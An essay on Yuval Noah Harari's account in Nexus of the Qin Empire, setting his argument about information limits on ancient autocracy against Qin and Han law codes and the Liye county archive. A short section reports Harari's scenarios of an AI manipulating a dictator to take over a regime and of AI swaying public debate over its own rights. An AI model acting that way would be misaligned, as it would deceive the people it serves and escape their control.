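# Harari's Nexus on the Qin Empire and the information limits of ancient autocracy

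## What Harari claims about the Qin Empire and about AI

The Qin Empire (221–206 BCE) was the first state to rule most of what was then China from a single capital, and it lasted fifteen years. In *Nexus* (2024), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari presents it as the most ambitious attempt at totalitarian rule before modern times. He argues that the attempt failed partly because an ancient government could not watch, reach and supervise tens of millions of people. The telegraph and radio later provided much of that ability, and he thinks artificial intelligence could extend control further than any twentieth-century police state did.

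*Nexus* is a general history of information networks, from Stone Age storytelling to AI, and only a few of its pages cover Qin. Those pages matter because Harari claims that large-scale totalitarianism was impossible before modern communications. A single ancient empire that achieved it would disprove this, and Qin is the obvious candidate.

### The empire in outline

For about 250 years before 221 BCE, rival kingdoms fought over the Yellow River and Yangzi valleys. The westernmost, Qin, had its capital at Xianyang, near modern Xi'an. It conquered its last major rival in 221, and its king took a new title. Historians call him Qin Shi Huang, which The Analog Antiquarian's *The Qin Dynasty* (2022) translates as "The First Emperor of the Qin". He died in 210, and revolts broke out the next year. In the traditional story, conscripts delayed by rain started the first one. By 206 the dynasty had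 fallen. The Han dynasty won the civil war that followed and ruled, with one short break, for about four hundred years.

The sinologist Yuri Pines, in *Messianic Emperor*, describes two camps in the debate over the short-lived Qin dynasty. One, which goes back to the Han scholar Dong Zhongshu in the second century BCE, treats Qin as a violent aberration. The other, strongest among historians of institutions, treats it as part of a continuous development. In this vein, Cai Yong, writing in the second century CE, called Qin "the forerunner of the Han". Harari leans towards the first camp. In his account, Qin overreached and the Han emperors settled for less. If the second camp is right, much of the Qin system of government survived the dynasty, and only part of the design failed.

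### Autocracy, totalitarianism and Nero

Harari bases his political argument in chapter 5, "Decisions: A Brief History of Democracy and Totalitarianism", on his definitions of autocracy and totalitarianism. An autocratic ruler faces no legal limits but many technical limits on carrying out his will. A totalitarian regime assumes it is infallible and seeks to control every part of everyone's life, and many of those technical limits no longer apply.

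Harari includes infallibility because he sorts regimes by whether they can correct their own mistakes. In *Unstoppable Us*, a Next Big Idea Club interview from before *Nexus*, he said that the United States Constitution and the Ten Commandments both originally endorsed slavery, but only the Constitution included a procedure for amending itself.

His example of an autocrat is the Roman emperor Nero, who had his own mother killed and could do the same to any senator who displeased him, but could not find out what people were saying about him in a distant province. According to Harari, Nero had about 10,000 administrators and 350,000 soldiers for the whole empire, numbers limited by the taxes a farming economy could provide, and no fast way to send them orders. Using a common estimate of 60 million inhabitants, that is one administrator for every 6,000 people. This ratio understates how much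 government Rome had, since the cities largely ran themselves through local councils. Nero terrorized his family, his court and the aristocracy, but most of his subjects were beyond his reach.

Harari applies the same reasoning to democracy. He told the Next Big Idea Club that ancient democracies were the size of a city because people in different parts of the Roman Empire could not hold a discussion with one another. Manuscrypts' *Nexus* (2026) reproduces a passage from Harari's book that credits newspapers and telegraphs with opening the door to "both large-scale democracy and large-scale totalitarianism". So either system requires such technology at large scale, but the technology doesn't determine which one a country gets.

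### What Qin tried to do

Harari discusses Qin, the hard case, in a section called "Sparta and Qin". Sparta was a city-state, small enough for citizens to monitor each other's upbringing, meals and marriages without much equipment. Qin tried to do something similar across an empire.

The regime forced regional elites to move to Xianyang, where it could watch them and they had no followers. It imposed one script and one set of weights and measures, built roads out from the capital, and made people carry written permits to enter or leave sensitive regions. It put men into groups of five, whose members had to report one another's crimes and could be punished for them. Every man also held a rank, as in an army, and his conduct could raise or lower it. Officials could be punished for very small lapses. One rule fined the man in charge of a granary if it had three or more rat holes and reprimanded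 him if it had two. The government banned books that favoured rival philosophies or rival versions of the past, and took its own doctrine from Legalism, the later name for thinkers who advised rule by uniform law, reward and punishment.

Harari qualifies this list. He writes that a totalitarian scheme "might have been launched" under the Qin, and that it is "highly questionable" how far the regime carried out its measures. He points out that officials in an office can invent any number of rules, but doubts that anyone went round the whole empire counting rat holes. The reviewer in the Australian Book Review omits these doubts and refers to the "totalitarian Qin regime".

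Some of the difficulty comes from the definition of totalitarianism, which combines an aim (control over everything) with a condition (the removal of many technical limits). On Harari's reading, Qin had the aim but still faced the limits. He can therefore call Qin a totalitarian experiment in the third century BCE, referring to what its government wanted, while maintaining that totalitarianism on such a scale was impossible. Historians dispute whether the word fits even in that sense. Before Harari, Tarmo Kulmar had argued in the journal *Folklore* that Qin was an early totalitarian state, more obviously so than the Inca Empire, and had credited the Russian sinologist Leonid Vasilyev with calling Legalism a totalitarian philosophy in 1989.

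Harari gives several causes for the Qin Empire's collapse. Harsh laws, heavy taxes and conscription, and the treatment of the old elites bred resentment. Organizing the whole society for war strained the economy. An agrarian state could not pay for enough officials and soldiers to suppress the resentment, and information moved too slowly for Xianyang to control every town and village. Only the last cause is about information, and it explains why the government could not contain a revolt rather than why people revolted. With telegraph lines, the government would have heard of the uprisings sooner, but its subjects would have hated it just as much.

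### Stalin, and five parts of the problem

Harari's contrasting example is the Soviet Union under Stalin, which had 1.6 million civilian officials in 1939. Its secret police had 270,000 agents in 1937, as well as informers. The country had roughly 170 million people, or about one official for every hundred, compared with one for every 6,000 under Nero. The comparison is loose because the Soviet state also needed officials to run factories and farms, but the gap is large enough that the contrast still holds.

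What closed it? The telegraph and radio let Moscow send an order across eleven time zones in minutes. They did not pay anybody's salary. An industrial economy did that, and Harari allows for it when he blames Nero's thin staff on the Roman tax base. "Modern technology" therefore covers at least two different changes, and it helps to divide the problem of control into parts to see which invention acts on which:

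- Collecting is finding out what people do and say. Qin relied on neighbours who informed on each other, and on officials who checked permits.
- Transmitting is getting the report to the capital and the order back. Qin had roads, and messengers to travel them.
- Processing is reading what arrives, comparing it with what is already on file, and deciding what to do.
- Honest reporting is whether those who send the reports tell the truth, given what may happen to them if they do. Fear of the ruler makes this worse.
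- Enforcement is having people on the spot who can act.

The first four are limits on information. Enforcement is a separate limit that depends on staff and money: a ruler may know exactly who is disobeying him in a remote county and have nobody there to make the arrest. The telegraph and radio transformed how information was transmitted, and industrial wealth paid for enforcers and many more collectors. Clerks still processed information in their heads, and reporting may well have become less honest.

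### Where AI comes in

Harari's discussion of AI in chapter 7, "Relentless: The Network Is Always On", and chapter 10, "Totalitarianism: All Power to the Algorithms?", starts from the clerks. He says older police states could gather more information than their staff could read, and that AI can read it.

Harari summarised the argument in the Romanian outlet Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. At its height the Securitate, the secret police of Nicolae Ceauşescu's Romania, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers, and it still could not keep track of everyone all the time. The arithmetic supports him, since Romania had around 23 million people and each agent would have had to follow more than 500 of them day and night. Even with every informer working full time, each agent or informer would have had about fifty people to follow. Harari says a future Ceauşescu would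 not need so many agents and informers, because phones, cameras, microphones and drones would watch people, and AI would go through the recordings and punish dissent. He thinks this has begun in Iran, where facial recognition cameras identify women driving without a hijab and the authorities may confiscate the car.

In that picture, cheap sensors and phones solve the problem of collecting information, and would do so even without AI. AI solves the problem this creates, which is processing all that information.

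Harari's own history also suggests that AI addresses a different shortage from the ones Qin faced. Qin lacked fast messages and enough officials. The Soviet Union had both but ran short of the capacity to make sense of the information it received, and AI relieves that later shortage. Stalin already had most of what the First Emperor lacked, so AI would not be the first technology to give it to a ruler.

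Harari made the point about processing at greater length in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an essay for *The Atlantic*. He described democracy as a data-processing system that spreads information and decisions among many people, and dictatorship as one that concentrates them. Concentration was inefficient with twentieth-century technology because nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough to decide well, and he counted this among the reasons the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. He argued that machine learning could turn this handicap into an advantage because it improves with more data. A state that pools the records of a billion people, with no regard for privacy, will get better algorithms than one that holds partial records on a million.

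This claim is different from the one about surveillance, though the two are easy to confuse. Harari's example is a government that orders everyone to have their DNA sequenced and so gains an advantage in medical research. That would make a dictatorship more competitive, but it would not by itself increase surveillance, and it has little to do with whether the Qin government in Xianyang could monitor life in a village.

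His main example of surveillance in the essay is the occupied West Bank. He writes that algorithms sift Palestinians' calls, posts and movements, so surprisingly few Israeli soldiers can control about 2.5 million people. If that is right, better processing also makes enforcement easier, because a small force needs to go only where the software directs it. In the same passage, he describes an error that shows the risk of relying on such software. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning". Facebook's translation software rendered the greeting as "Hurt them", and security forces arrested him, then released him after finding the mistake.

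### The dictator as captive

Harari thinks AI also poses a danger to dictators. In the Spotmedia interview he points out that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution. The danger came from their subordinates, who might overthrow them or reduce them to puppets. A ruler who hands his security apparatus to an AI gains another subordinate, possibly the most capable he has ever had, and does not know how to control it.

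In chapter 10 Harari's precedent for an AI capturing a dictatorship is the emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, to decide what news reached him. Sejanus could do this because power was centralised. An AI trying to capture the United States government would still face Congress, the courts, the state governors and the press, even if it had learned to manipulate the president. In a dictatorship, Harari told Spotmedia, it "needs to manipulate just a single paranoid individual". In remarks transcribed on archive.tw, he says the only thing missing is for those at the top to trust the algorithm enough.

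The counterpoint concerns honest reporting. An algorithm has no family to protect and no fear of the camps, so it lacks the usual human motives for telling the ruler what he wants to hear. But a ruler who depends on one channel for everything he knows cannot check that channel, whether it is an adviser like Sejanus or an algorithm. Chapter 10 contains a related worry that these regimes govern largely by terror, which no one yet knows how to use on a chatbot.

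### Where the idea comes from, and how it has changed

Little of the underlying theory is new. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, whom Harari cites, argued in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956) that totalitarian rule was a new kind of autocracy that only modern technology made possible. They listed near-monopolies of mass communication and effective weapons among its defining traits, and an ancient emperor could have had neither in the sense they meant.

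Harari's distinction between legal and technical limits closely resembles one that the sociologist Michael Mann drew in a 1984 article. Mann separated despotic power, which is what rulers may do without negotiating with anyone, from infrastructural power, which is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Nero had a great deal of despotic power but not much infrastructural power. Mann's terms have one advantage over Harari's, because infrastructural power does not imply tyranny. A modern democracy that taxes wages at source has far more of it than Rome did. Mann counted literacy, coinage, weights and measures, and fast communication among its sources. Qin standardised or built up nearly all of these, so much of Harari's list could describe ordinary state-building as well as a totalitarian scheme.

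Harari has changed his view since 2018 on whether AI will obey people. In the *Atlantic* essay he told readers to fear AI because "it will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". By the time of *Nexus* he was saying nearly the opposite. *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, his interview with the magazine *Noema*, introduces AI as "an alien agent" rather than a tool. His scenario of a dictator held captive by AI makes sense only under the later view, since an AI that always obeyed could hardly control its owner.

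The 2025 paperback of *Nexus* adds an afterword and keeps the original chapter plan. In August 2026, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026), reported Harari as saying that advanced AI systems could soon use what they know about individual users to sway public debate over the systems' own rights. In that scenario, the AI pursues its own interests, and the public is as vulnerable to it as any dictator.

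## What the histories and law codes say the Qin tried to control

Until the 1970s, most of what historians knew about Qin rule came from the *Records* (*Shiji*), a history of China that Sima Qian, an official under Emperor Wu of the Han, completed roughly a century after the Qin dynasty fell. The stories of the burning of the books and the conscripts delayed by rain both come from the *Records*. Since then, archaeologists and looters have dug up Qin laws written on bamboo slips. These are better evidence of what the government demanded, because officials used them at the time, but they do not show that people obeyed.

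### Sima Qian's story of the fall

Father and son rarely explained how they edited their sources. To see how far they shaped the story, Tong (2021), in *Framing the Qin collapse*, compared passages of the *Records* with manuscripts that contain parallel versions. One of these, the *Zhao Zheng shu*, is a short narrative on fifty bamboo strips, now at Peking University. Looters took it from a tomb, so its origin is uncertain, though Tong accepts it as genuine. In it, the chief minister Li Si and Ziying, a member of the royal house, give four speeches warning the Second Emperor, Huhai, against his policies. The text repeats after each speech that the king did not listen.

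Tong argues that the Simas condensed Ziying's warning and rearranged a speech by Li Si to fit a single account of the collapse. Its lessons are that rulers fail when they abandon the practices of antiquity or when nobody at court gives or accepts criticism. Sima Qian blames Meng Tian, the general who built an expensive road to the northern frontier, for failing to object while the country was still recovering from war. Some scholars also read the *Records* as veiled criticism of the Han government.

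The manuscript also contradicts the *Records* on how Huhai came to the throne. In the manuscript, the dying First Emperor approves him as heir, while in the *Records* he gets the throne through a plot. Kulmar, who calls Sima Qian's chapter on the First Emperor accurate and reliable, retells the plot as history.

Tong concludes that the *Records* combine many separate narratives, each only as good as the evidence behind it. One example is the account of the book ban of 213 BCE. Harari retells the quarrel that supposedly led to it, in which a scholar urged the emperor to share out power as the Zhou kings had done, and Li Si replied that scholars should stop using the past to criticise the present. Tong (2023), in *The Reformation of Social Order in the Qin Empire*, thinks the quarrel probably comes from a later anecdote, whose author knew little about how Qin officials wrote. Court scholars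 like this one had almost no say in policy, so it is hard to believe that one provoked so drastic a decree. But Tong thinks the text of the ban itself looks like a genuine imperial decision.

### The laws in an official's tomb

In 1975 archaeologists at Shuihudi, in the central province of Hubei, opened the tomb of Xi, a minor official buried in 217 BCE. His coffin held more than a thousand bamboo slips. Many are legal texts, including statutes and questions and answers about hard cases. Most of these laws are older than the empire, so they show the system that Qin brought to the lands it conquered.

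The laws cover granaries, coinage, household registration, labour service, theft and assault, often in great detail. Conscripts who built a town wall had to guarantee it for a year. If it collapsed sooner, they had to rebuild it without credit towards their service, and the officials in charge were penalised. A county could not demolish or alter a public building without permission from higher authorities.

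The registration rules show how mutual liability worked. Old men were exempt from labour service, so men had a reason to lie about their age. Jin (2026), in *Economic Institutions in the Qin and Han Dynasties*, quotes the penalty for lying, a fine of two suits of armour. If the village chief and elder had not reported the liar, they owed one suit each. Every household in his group of five owed a shield, and the government banished them all.

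This let the state collect information with little effort. No official in the county seat could tell how old a farmer was, but his neighbours could, and the fine gave them a reason to report it. The weakness was that once the neighbours had kept quiet for a year, they were guilty too, and the whole group then had the same reason to stay quiet.

The lawmakers also worried about false reports. If a man denounced someone in his own group to avoid punishment and the accusation was wrong, he suffered that punishment himself. The law limited what neighbours had to answer for. In one of the questions and answers, an intruder wounds a man at home, and the man shouts for help while his neighbours, the village chief and the elder are all out. The neighbours go free if they really were away, but the chief and the elder are still held responsible.

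Families had some protection from informers. Tong explains that before the empire, officials had to reject any case in which a child or slave accused the head of the household of killing or mutilating another of his children or slaves. The government probably dropped this rule shortly before 221 BCE.

Harari writes that anyone who failed to report a criminal would be killed. This matches Sima Qian's account of the reforms of Shang Yang, the Legalist minister who reorganised Qin in the 350s BCE. In Kulmar's summary, anyone who did not report a crime was to be cut in half. The Shuihudi laws punished hiding a neighbour's false age with a fine of a shield and banishment. More serious crimes may well have carried harsher penalties, and the rules may have softened over a century, but the laws that Xi had to hand graded their punishments.

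The Qin state suspected officials at least as much as farmers. A second collection of Qin laws, which the Yuelu Academy in Hunan bought on the Hong Kong antiques market in 2007, includes a rule for anyone who collected taxes or sold state goods. He had to put the money in a sealed box with a narrow slot, write a contract in three parts, and let the payer watch the coins go in. The government in Xianyang couldn't observe county transactions itself, so it used the payer as a witness.

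### Death for arriving late?

Historians can also use excavated law to test the most famous story about the revolt. In 209 BCE Chen Sheng and Wu Guang were leading a party of conscripts north when rain and floods stopped them. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Chen Sheng*, the men were soldiers on their way to defend Yuyang, on the frontier, and the legal penalty for arriving late was death. Since they already faced execution, they rebelled. Harari repeats this as "one account" of how the revolt began.

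The Shuihudi statute on labour service is far milder. A delay of three to five days brought a reprimand, six to ten days a fine of one shield, and more than ten days a fine of one suit of armour. The fine for failing to turn out at all was two suits. Rain cancelled the levy. Other Qin labour rules also made allowances. Under a statute in the Yuelu collection, officials had to call up the wealthy first in the growing season and leave the poor until farm work was slack. A conscript could go home to bury a parent, grandparent, wife or child, and make up the days afterwards.

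Sima Qian, or his source, did not necessarily invent the death penalty, because the statute concerns labourers whom officials levied for the court, and Chen Sheng's men were going to a garrison. Historians have long distinguished between labour and military service. Miyake Kiyoshi (宮宅, 2019), in *秦代徭役・兵役制度の再檢討*, a re-examination of the two systems under the Qin, starts from the classic scheme of the Japanese historian Hamaguchi Shigekuni, who separated a month's labour each year in a man's home county from a year's guard duty on the frontier. Later scholars have criticised Hamaguchi on many points but mostly kept that framework.

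Military law could be harsher. Early Han statutes prescribed cutting in two at the waist for soldiers who surrendered a fort or abandoned it under attack. Conscripts who merely ran away from a garrison faced lighter penalties, which makes death for lateness look less likely. But in 121 BCE the Han court sentenced the general Zhang Qian to death for missing a rendezvous with another army, though he bought his way out. Nobody knows whether a similar rule applied to Qin peasants on their way to a garrison. The labour statute doesn't specify who paid the fines, and it may have been the officials in charge of the party.

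Chen Sheng also had a motive to exaggerate, since he was trying to start a rebellion. In Sima Qian's version, he tells the men that even if they escape beheading, six or seven in ten of those on frontier duty die anyway. That would have been a reason to revolt whatever the law on lateness was. The story is still possible given the statute, but the statute is a reason not to treat it as proof that Qin law in general punished lateness with death.

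### The emperor's rules for family life

After unification the government regulated private life more closely than the older Shuihudi laws had. Tong draws on ordinances in the Yuelu collection. One, from 221 BCE, forbade people to call their mother's new husband "temporary father" or to treat half-siblings by a different father as brothers and sisters. Offenders had their beards and sideburns shaved off and became bondservants. Children of the first marriage had to keep a separate household register and could not share property with the stepfather's family.

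The penalty for beating a grandparent rose from tattooing and hard labour to execution in the marketplace. Another ordinance banned mourning and burial on two days in every ten, probably because the calendar linked those days with water, the element the dynasty had adopted. In the conquered territories, people below the seventh rank could not carry swords. The government also made people change names that contained the character *qin*.

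It also offered rewards. Local officials were to nominate people who served their parents well, respected their elders and set a good example, at most one for every thousand households. Officials paid a fine if they nominated the wrong person, left out the right one, or were careless about reading the ordinance aloud to the villagers, few of whom could read it.

Tong doubts that the weapons rules were practical. The ban on "temporary father" may also have been hard to enforce, because somebody had to overhear a child using the words at home and report the family. Only relatives and neighbours were in a position to do that, and they had to live with the family afterwards. Tong quotes the historians Anthony Barbieri-Low and Robin Yates, who say that statutes and ordinances "construct an idealized image" of law, society and bureaucracy.

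### Is "totalitarian" the right word?

Zhengyuan Fu, Harari's source on Legalism, called the Legalists totalitarians in the title of his 1996 book, *China's Legalists: The Earliest Totalitarians and Their Art of Ruling*. The label fits the ambitions of Han Fei, whose writings the First Emperor reportedly admired. Han Fei argued that the best way to stop treachery is to forbid it in people's minds, the next best in their speech, and the third best in their actions. But he was a theorist, and Tong notes that the emperor and Li Si never fully carried out his programme. They kept scholars of the old traditions at court, along with their books.

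Kulmar applies the word to the Qin state itself, finding that the government aimed for absolute control in its administration, economy, social policy and laws. Much of this rests on Sima Qian and on what the rulers intended. As for results, Kulmar reports that many peasants fled to the swamps and mountains as labour and military service grew heavier, and that wealthy merchants could buy their way out of conscription. Both facts are consistent with a government that could not fully enforce the control it sought.

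Charles Sanft gives a different picture in *Communication and Cooperation in Early Imperial China*. He argues that no government can work without cooperation and that the Qin sought it through a publicity campaign, using media that ranged from bronze and stone inscriptions to roads and the bureaucracy. The emperor toured the empire and put up inscribed stones on mountains. His officials issued standard weights and measures engraved with the announcement that he had conquered all the rival lords and that the people were at peace. Anyone buying grain in a market might see this message.

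Harari cites Sanft and lists the roads and the standard measures, but only as tools of centralisation. He leaves out their use as publicity, which matters for his argument about information because telling millions of people the same thing is much easier than finding out what each of them is doing. An ancient government could spread a message fairly well with carved stones, coins and officials reading aloud, and this may have secured some of the obedience that it couldn't enforce.

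Tong thinks historians have taken this argument too far. He argues that the inscriptions were ceremonial texts praising the emperor, and that anyone who relies on them will miss the coercion in the ordinances. This seems right but incomplete, because the order about virtuous villagers combined persuasion and threat, with public readings, rewards and fines for officials.

The inscriptions also bear on Harari's definition of totalitarianism, which requires a regime that believes it cannot be wrong. The best evidence that the Qin met this requirement is in Pines's study of how the First Emperor presented himself. Thinkers of the previous centuries assumed that real kings were mediocre and needed ministers to advise and correct them. They also looked forward to a "True Monarch", a sage who would unite the world and need no correction. The philosopher Xunzi wrote of this monarch that "the one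 who differs from him is wrong". The First Emperor claimed to be this figure, a posture Pines calls messianic. He declared in his inscriptions that he had surpassed the legendary sage kings, that everyone obeyed him, and that war would never return.

Harari also cites Pines, and shortly after his pages on Qin he describes the Bolsheviks as people with a messianic mission who believed their party was always right. He never compares them with the First Emperor, though the comparison would have strengthened his case. The inscriptions present the emperor as infallible, but Tong points out that ministers and governors drafted many policies and sometimes altered the emperor's own, so in practice he accepted corrections.

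Pines also explains the collapse differently from Harari. His encyclopedia chapter *China, imperial* (2016) describes the Qin bureaucracy as highly centralised and impressively effective, able to make full use of the empire's people and resources. It called up so many people that it provoked huge uprisings. Harari agrees about the resentment but thinks that Xianyang could not control the villages, whereas Pines thinks the government reached them very well, at least when it wanted men.

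### What the Han kept

Harari calls the Han attitude "more realistic, less draconian" and attributes the change largely to the limits of ancient information technology. If he is right, early Han law should look noticeably looser than Qin law.

Archaeologists found a large collection of early Han statutes in the 1980s, in a tomb at Zhangjiashan in Hubei. They date from 186 BCE, twenty years after the end of the Qin, and according to Tong the early Han took over most of its penal law from the Qin. The collection includes the rule about the sealed money box, nearly word for word. Neighbours still had to form groups of five and watch one another's comings and goings. *The Basic Unit of an Empire*, a University of Hamburg study of the household system, finds that both governments encouraged adult sons to set up separate households, because more households meant more tax and labour.

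Jin describes the Zhangjiashan registration rules as even stricter than the Qin ones. Anyone who misreported an age by three years or more had his beard and sideburns shaved off as a formal punishment. Counties kept five kinds of register in sealed boxes, and a clerk who opened one improperly owed four ounces of gold. Han lawmakers also tried to control how people informed on one another. American University's *10 Types of Punishments and Associated Crimes in the Zhangjiashan Legal Texts* (2022) lists anonymous denunciation in the same class of crimes as gang robbery and grave-robbing.

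The Han loosened its hold in other ways. The founder left much of the east to kings, most of whom were soon his own relatives. The government repealed the book ban in 191 BCE, and in the 160s Emperor Wen abolished tattooing and other mutilating punishments. Over the next century, though, the court took back most of the kings' power, using the same horses, roads and bamboo slips as before. Jin finds that after Emperor Wen, household registers became more detailed and recorded people's appearance, height, disabilities and property, although the land registers probably became simpler.

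Technology can't explain why the Han was milder than the Qin, because the two had the same technology. It may have limited how much either could control, and Harari could fairly say that the Han emperors had learned from the Qin where that limit was. He could also say that Han statutes, like Qin ones, are only evidence of intentions. But the Han mostly gave up punishment, censorship and, for a time, territory. It kept the registers and the groups of five, through which the government gathered information about its subjects. If slow messages and a shortage of clerks had forced the Han to control less, the paperwork should have been among the first things to go.

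## What county records show about how far Qin control reached

Historians have evidence of what Qin officials actually did in the files of Qianling, a county in the mountains of what is now western Hunan. Archaeologists found the files in 2002 in an old well in the town of Liye. They recovered more than 36,000 pieces of wood and bamboo, about half of them with writing. The files date from 222 BCE, when Qin set up the county on conquered land, to 208 BCE, when the empire was falling apart. *Categorizing Laborers* (Ma 2021), a study of one of the longer documents, reports that the excavators had published 6,050 pieces by 2017. Records that seem to be missing may therefore be among the unpublished pieces.

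Harari doubts both that rat holes were counted and that peasants in remote hamlets really lived in groups of five. Qianling is a good place to check both, because it was about as remote as any directly governed part of the empire. It was also an unusual county, with 191 registered households in 219 BCE and 152 in 212, while a single district in the same region had 1,196 under the Han. One account lists 226 convicts. *The Basic Unit of an Empire* describes Qianling as a settlement made up largely of immigrants: officials, soldiers, convicts and families whom the government had moved there.

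Qianling's records could lead us to overestimate or underestimate Qin control elsewhere. A garrison town full of convicts was probably easier to supervise than an ordinary farming county. But Qianling was also far from the capital, and Qin had only just conquered it.

### Groups of five on the frontier

In 2005 archaeologists found 51 fragments of household registers in the town's moat. One, from about 222 BCE, lists Huangde of Nanyang village, who held the fourth rank. A word before his name marks him as one of the Chu people, whom Qin had just conquered. Below him are his wife, three young sons and three young daughters, and all but one of their names are legible. The last entry is "Head of the Unit of Five".

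So Qin officials did put villagers into groups of five even here, almost as soon as they arrived. The register doesn't show whether Huangde ever reported a neighbour.

It also doesn't give anyone's age, although Qin law punished people for lying about theirs. *The Basic Unit of an Empire* suggests that officials either did not yet know how old their new subjects were or kept ages in a separate register. There is some evidence for both. In 221 BCE seventeen households moved to the county's central district without their age records. When officials there asked for the records, the head of Qiling district replied that he had none and no means of knowing the ages. Elsewhere a clerk recorded a woman's age as "about seventy".

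Other entries are precise. One village head registered a fair-skinned five-month-old baby who was two feet five inches tall in Qin measures, or about 58 centimetres.

The county also decided who could be a village head. In 215 BCE the head of Qiling district asked the county to appoint a head for Cheng, a village of 27 households. The magistrate's deputy refused because Cheng already had one. Yates (2013), in *The Qin Slips and Boards From Well No. 1, Liye, Hunan*, takes this as a sign that the state reached further down into the population than historians had realised.

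### What the officials counted

*Making Use of the Land* (Lander 2022) argues that the government wanted so much paperwork because grain is heavy. Qin took most of its taxes in grain, which it could not move very far except on a few navigable rivers. Officials in the capital had to decide how to use stores they would never see, so they needed local officials to report what was in them.

Qianling's offices kept lists of household members, conscript labour, boats, tools, debts, livestock, chestnut orchards and arrows, as well as lists of those lists. One set of granary inspections covered births, deaths and escapes among pigs, dogs, geese and convict labourers.

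Clerks on the frontier also counted rats. Several slips from the well record catches, often of ten rats, in places such as the granary kitchen. These records are of dead rats rather than rat holes, and they come from government buildings, so they don't show that inspectors went round the whole empire. But they do make the rule about rat holes seem less fanciful.

It is harder to tell whether the records were honest. A report of 218 BCE from Erchun, an outlying district, supposedly reached the county seat on the day it was written. Other reports from there took at least four days, and the note of arrival is in the same handwriting as the report. The historian Shen Gang suspects someone forged the date. Tong (2023), in *Appendices for State Power and Governance in Early Imperial China*, thinks that may be right, but adds that the slip could be a copy made at the county seat.

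The Han government later stopped trying to adjust the tax to each year's harvest, though it kept the household registers. Lander says it switched to a fixed annual tax on each field, which was much cheaper to run. The capital received less grain but spent less on administration, and local elites kept some of the surplus, which gave them a reason to support the empire. This change is a point in Harari's favour.

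### A shortage of people

Tong's *State Power and Governance in Early Imperial China* (2024) uses the archive to explain why the empire collapsed. Hong Yijun (洪亦君, 2025), reviewing the book in Chinese, summarises its argument as three gaps:

- The legitimacy gap lay between the rulers' ideology and what their new subjects believed. Qin tried to create a uniform class of administrators, with scribes at its centre, but its strict laws and the distinction between old and new subjects caused resentment.
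- The capacity gap was the failure of most local governments to carry out their basic functions, because they lacked officials, convicts and garrison soldiers.
- The security gap was the army's inability to protect the outlying territories. Slow communication made this worse.

A staff list from the well shows that the county was supposed to have 103 officials, but only 51 were at their posts. Fifteen posts were vacant, including two of the three most senior. The government itself had caused much of the shortage by sending nearly all the other missing officials away on business.

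The remaining officials filled in for one another. In Tong's tables, ten different men appear as acting deputy magistrate between 215 and 212 BCE. Qiling district had eight heads, all acting, in the Qin year that roughly matches 216 BCE. Some were probably covering for a travelling colleague, so the post did not necessarily fall vacant eight times. But a man who ran a district for a month can hardly have got to know its villages.

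Qianling had many officials for the ancient world, though. It had 103 posts and fewer than 200 households, or more than one post for every two households, although the same officials also managed convicts and soldiers. No farming economy could have paid for that many officials in every county. The Han official history counts about 120,000 officials across the empire near the end of the first century BCE, when the population was a little under 60 million. That is about one for every 480 people, roughly twelve times as many per head as in Harari's figures for Nero. If Qin had a similar ratio, Nero's empire is a poor guide to how thinly Qin was governed.

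Qianling was short of officials mainly because the state expected them to do so much. They had to run granaries, workshops, a post system and convict farms, and keep written records of it all.

### The convicts who did not farm

The document Ma studied concerns one of these tasks. Qin policy was to put convict labourers to work in the fields, except those the county needed for certain crafts and urgent jobs. Yan, who was the official in charge of convict labour at Qianling, and several colleagues failed to do this from 221 to 219 BCE. The magistrate's deputy reported the failure and proposed a punishment.

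The governor of Dongting, the commandery that oversaw Qianling, was still writing about the case in the summer of 213. His letter covered the ordinance, the years in which the convicts should have farmed and the officials' liability. His office then sent three reminders. The last reached Qianling 70 days after the date of the first letter.

Ma concludes that the Qin relied heavily on supervision and punishment to limit the damage from failures like this one. Supervision worked here in that the commandery found out who was responsible and pursued them. But this was six years after the last missed harvest, too late to get the grain, though the commandery could still punish Yan.

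### How long a message took

Messages moved quickly within the county. Letters between offices in the county seat arrived the same day or the next, and those from the outlying districts usually took four to six days. According to Hong, Tong found that these times met the official standard. The request for a second village head took three days to arrive, and the deputy's refusal left the next day. If the reply travelled at the same speed, it reached the district within about a week of the request.

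Communication beyond the county was much slower. Letters from Youyang, another county in the same commandery, took two to three weeks. Tong could use the dates of eleven letters or sets of letters from the commandery, but only one shows exactly how long it was in transit.

That letter concerned an order of 30 March 220 BCE, in which the governor told his counties to find labourers to carry weapons from Dongting to the capital and other commanderies. It was the busy season on the farms, so the counties were to use convicts and debtors before calling up farmers. Ma (2020), in *A Case Study of the Qin Wooden Administrative Documents*, found that the commandery had set no clear route and had not told the counties to tell one another what they had received. A neighbouring county therefore sent Qianling the same order twice. These copies arrived within about three weeks. The governor's office had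 hurriedly sent another letter two days after the first, but it took 29 days to arrive, by which time a month of the farming season had gone.

An official table of distances, which Yates translates, puts Qianling 910 *li* (about 380 kilometres) from Linyuan, a town to the east in the same commandery. Historians are unsure where the governor had his office in 220, but if the letter came from near Linyuan, it covered about 13 kilometres a day. An early Han statute required couriers to cover 200 *li* in a day and a night. At that speed, the letter would have reached Qianling in under five days.

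At the speed of the 29-day letter, sending a question from Qianling to the commandery and getting an answer would have taken about two months, plus the time the governor took to decide. No travel time to the capital is recorded, but it can be estimated. The table's distances add up to 1,805 *li* from Qianling to Yan, a town on the way north, and the rest of the road to Xianyang brings the total to roughly 3,000. Couriers who kept to the Han standard all the way could have carried a question to the capital and an answer back in a month. At the pace of the 29-day letter, the round trip would have taken more than six months. Most exchanges probably took somewhere between one and six months, since the main roads near the capital were better.

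Some letters took far longer because nobody dealt with them. In 214 BCE Yangling county sent the commandery twelve letters about men who owed fines and were serving as soldiers in Dongting. Yangling knew what each man owed, which in one case was 8,064 coins, but not which county he was in. It wrote again more than a year later. By Tong's count, each case took just over two years from the first letter to the last recorded arrival. Faster delivery would have helped little, because someone at the commandery had to look up the twelve names, and for a long time nobody seems to have done it.

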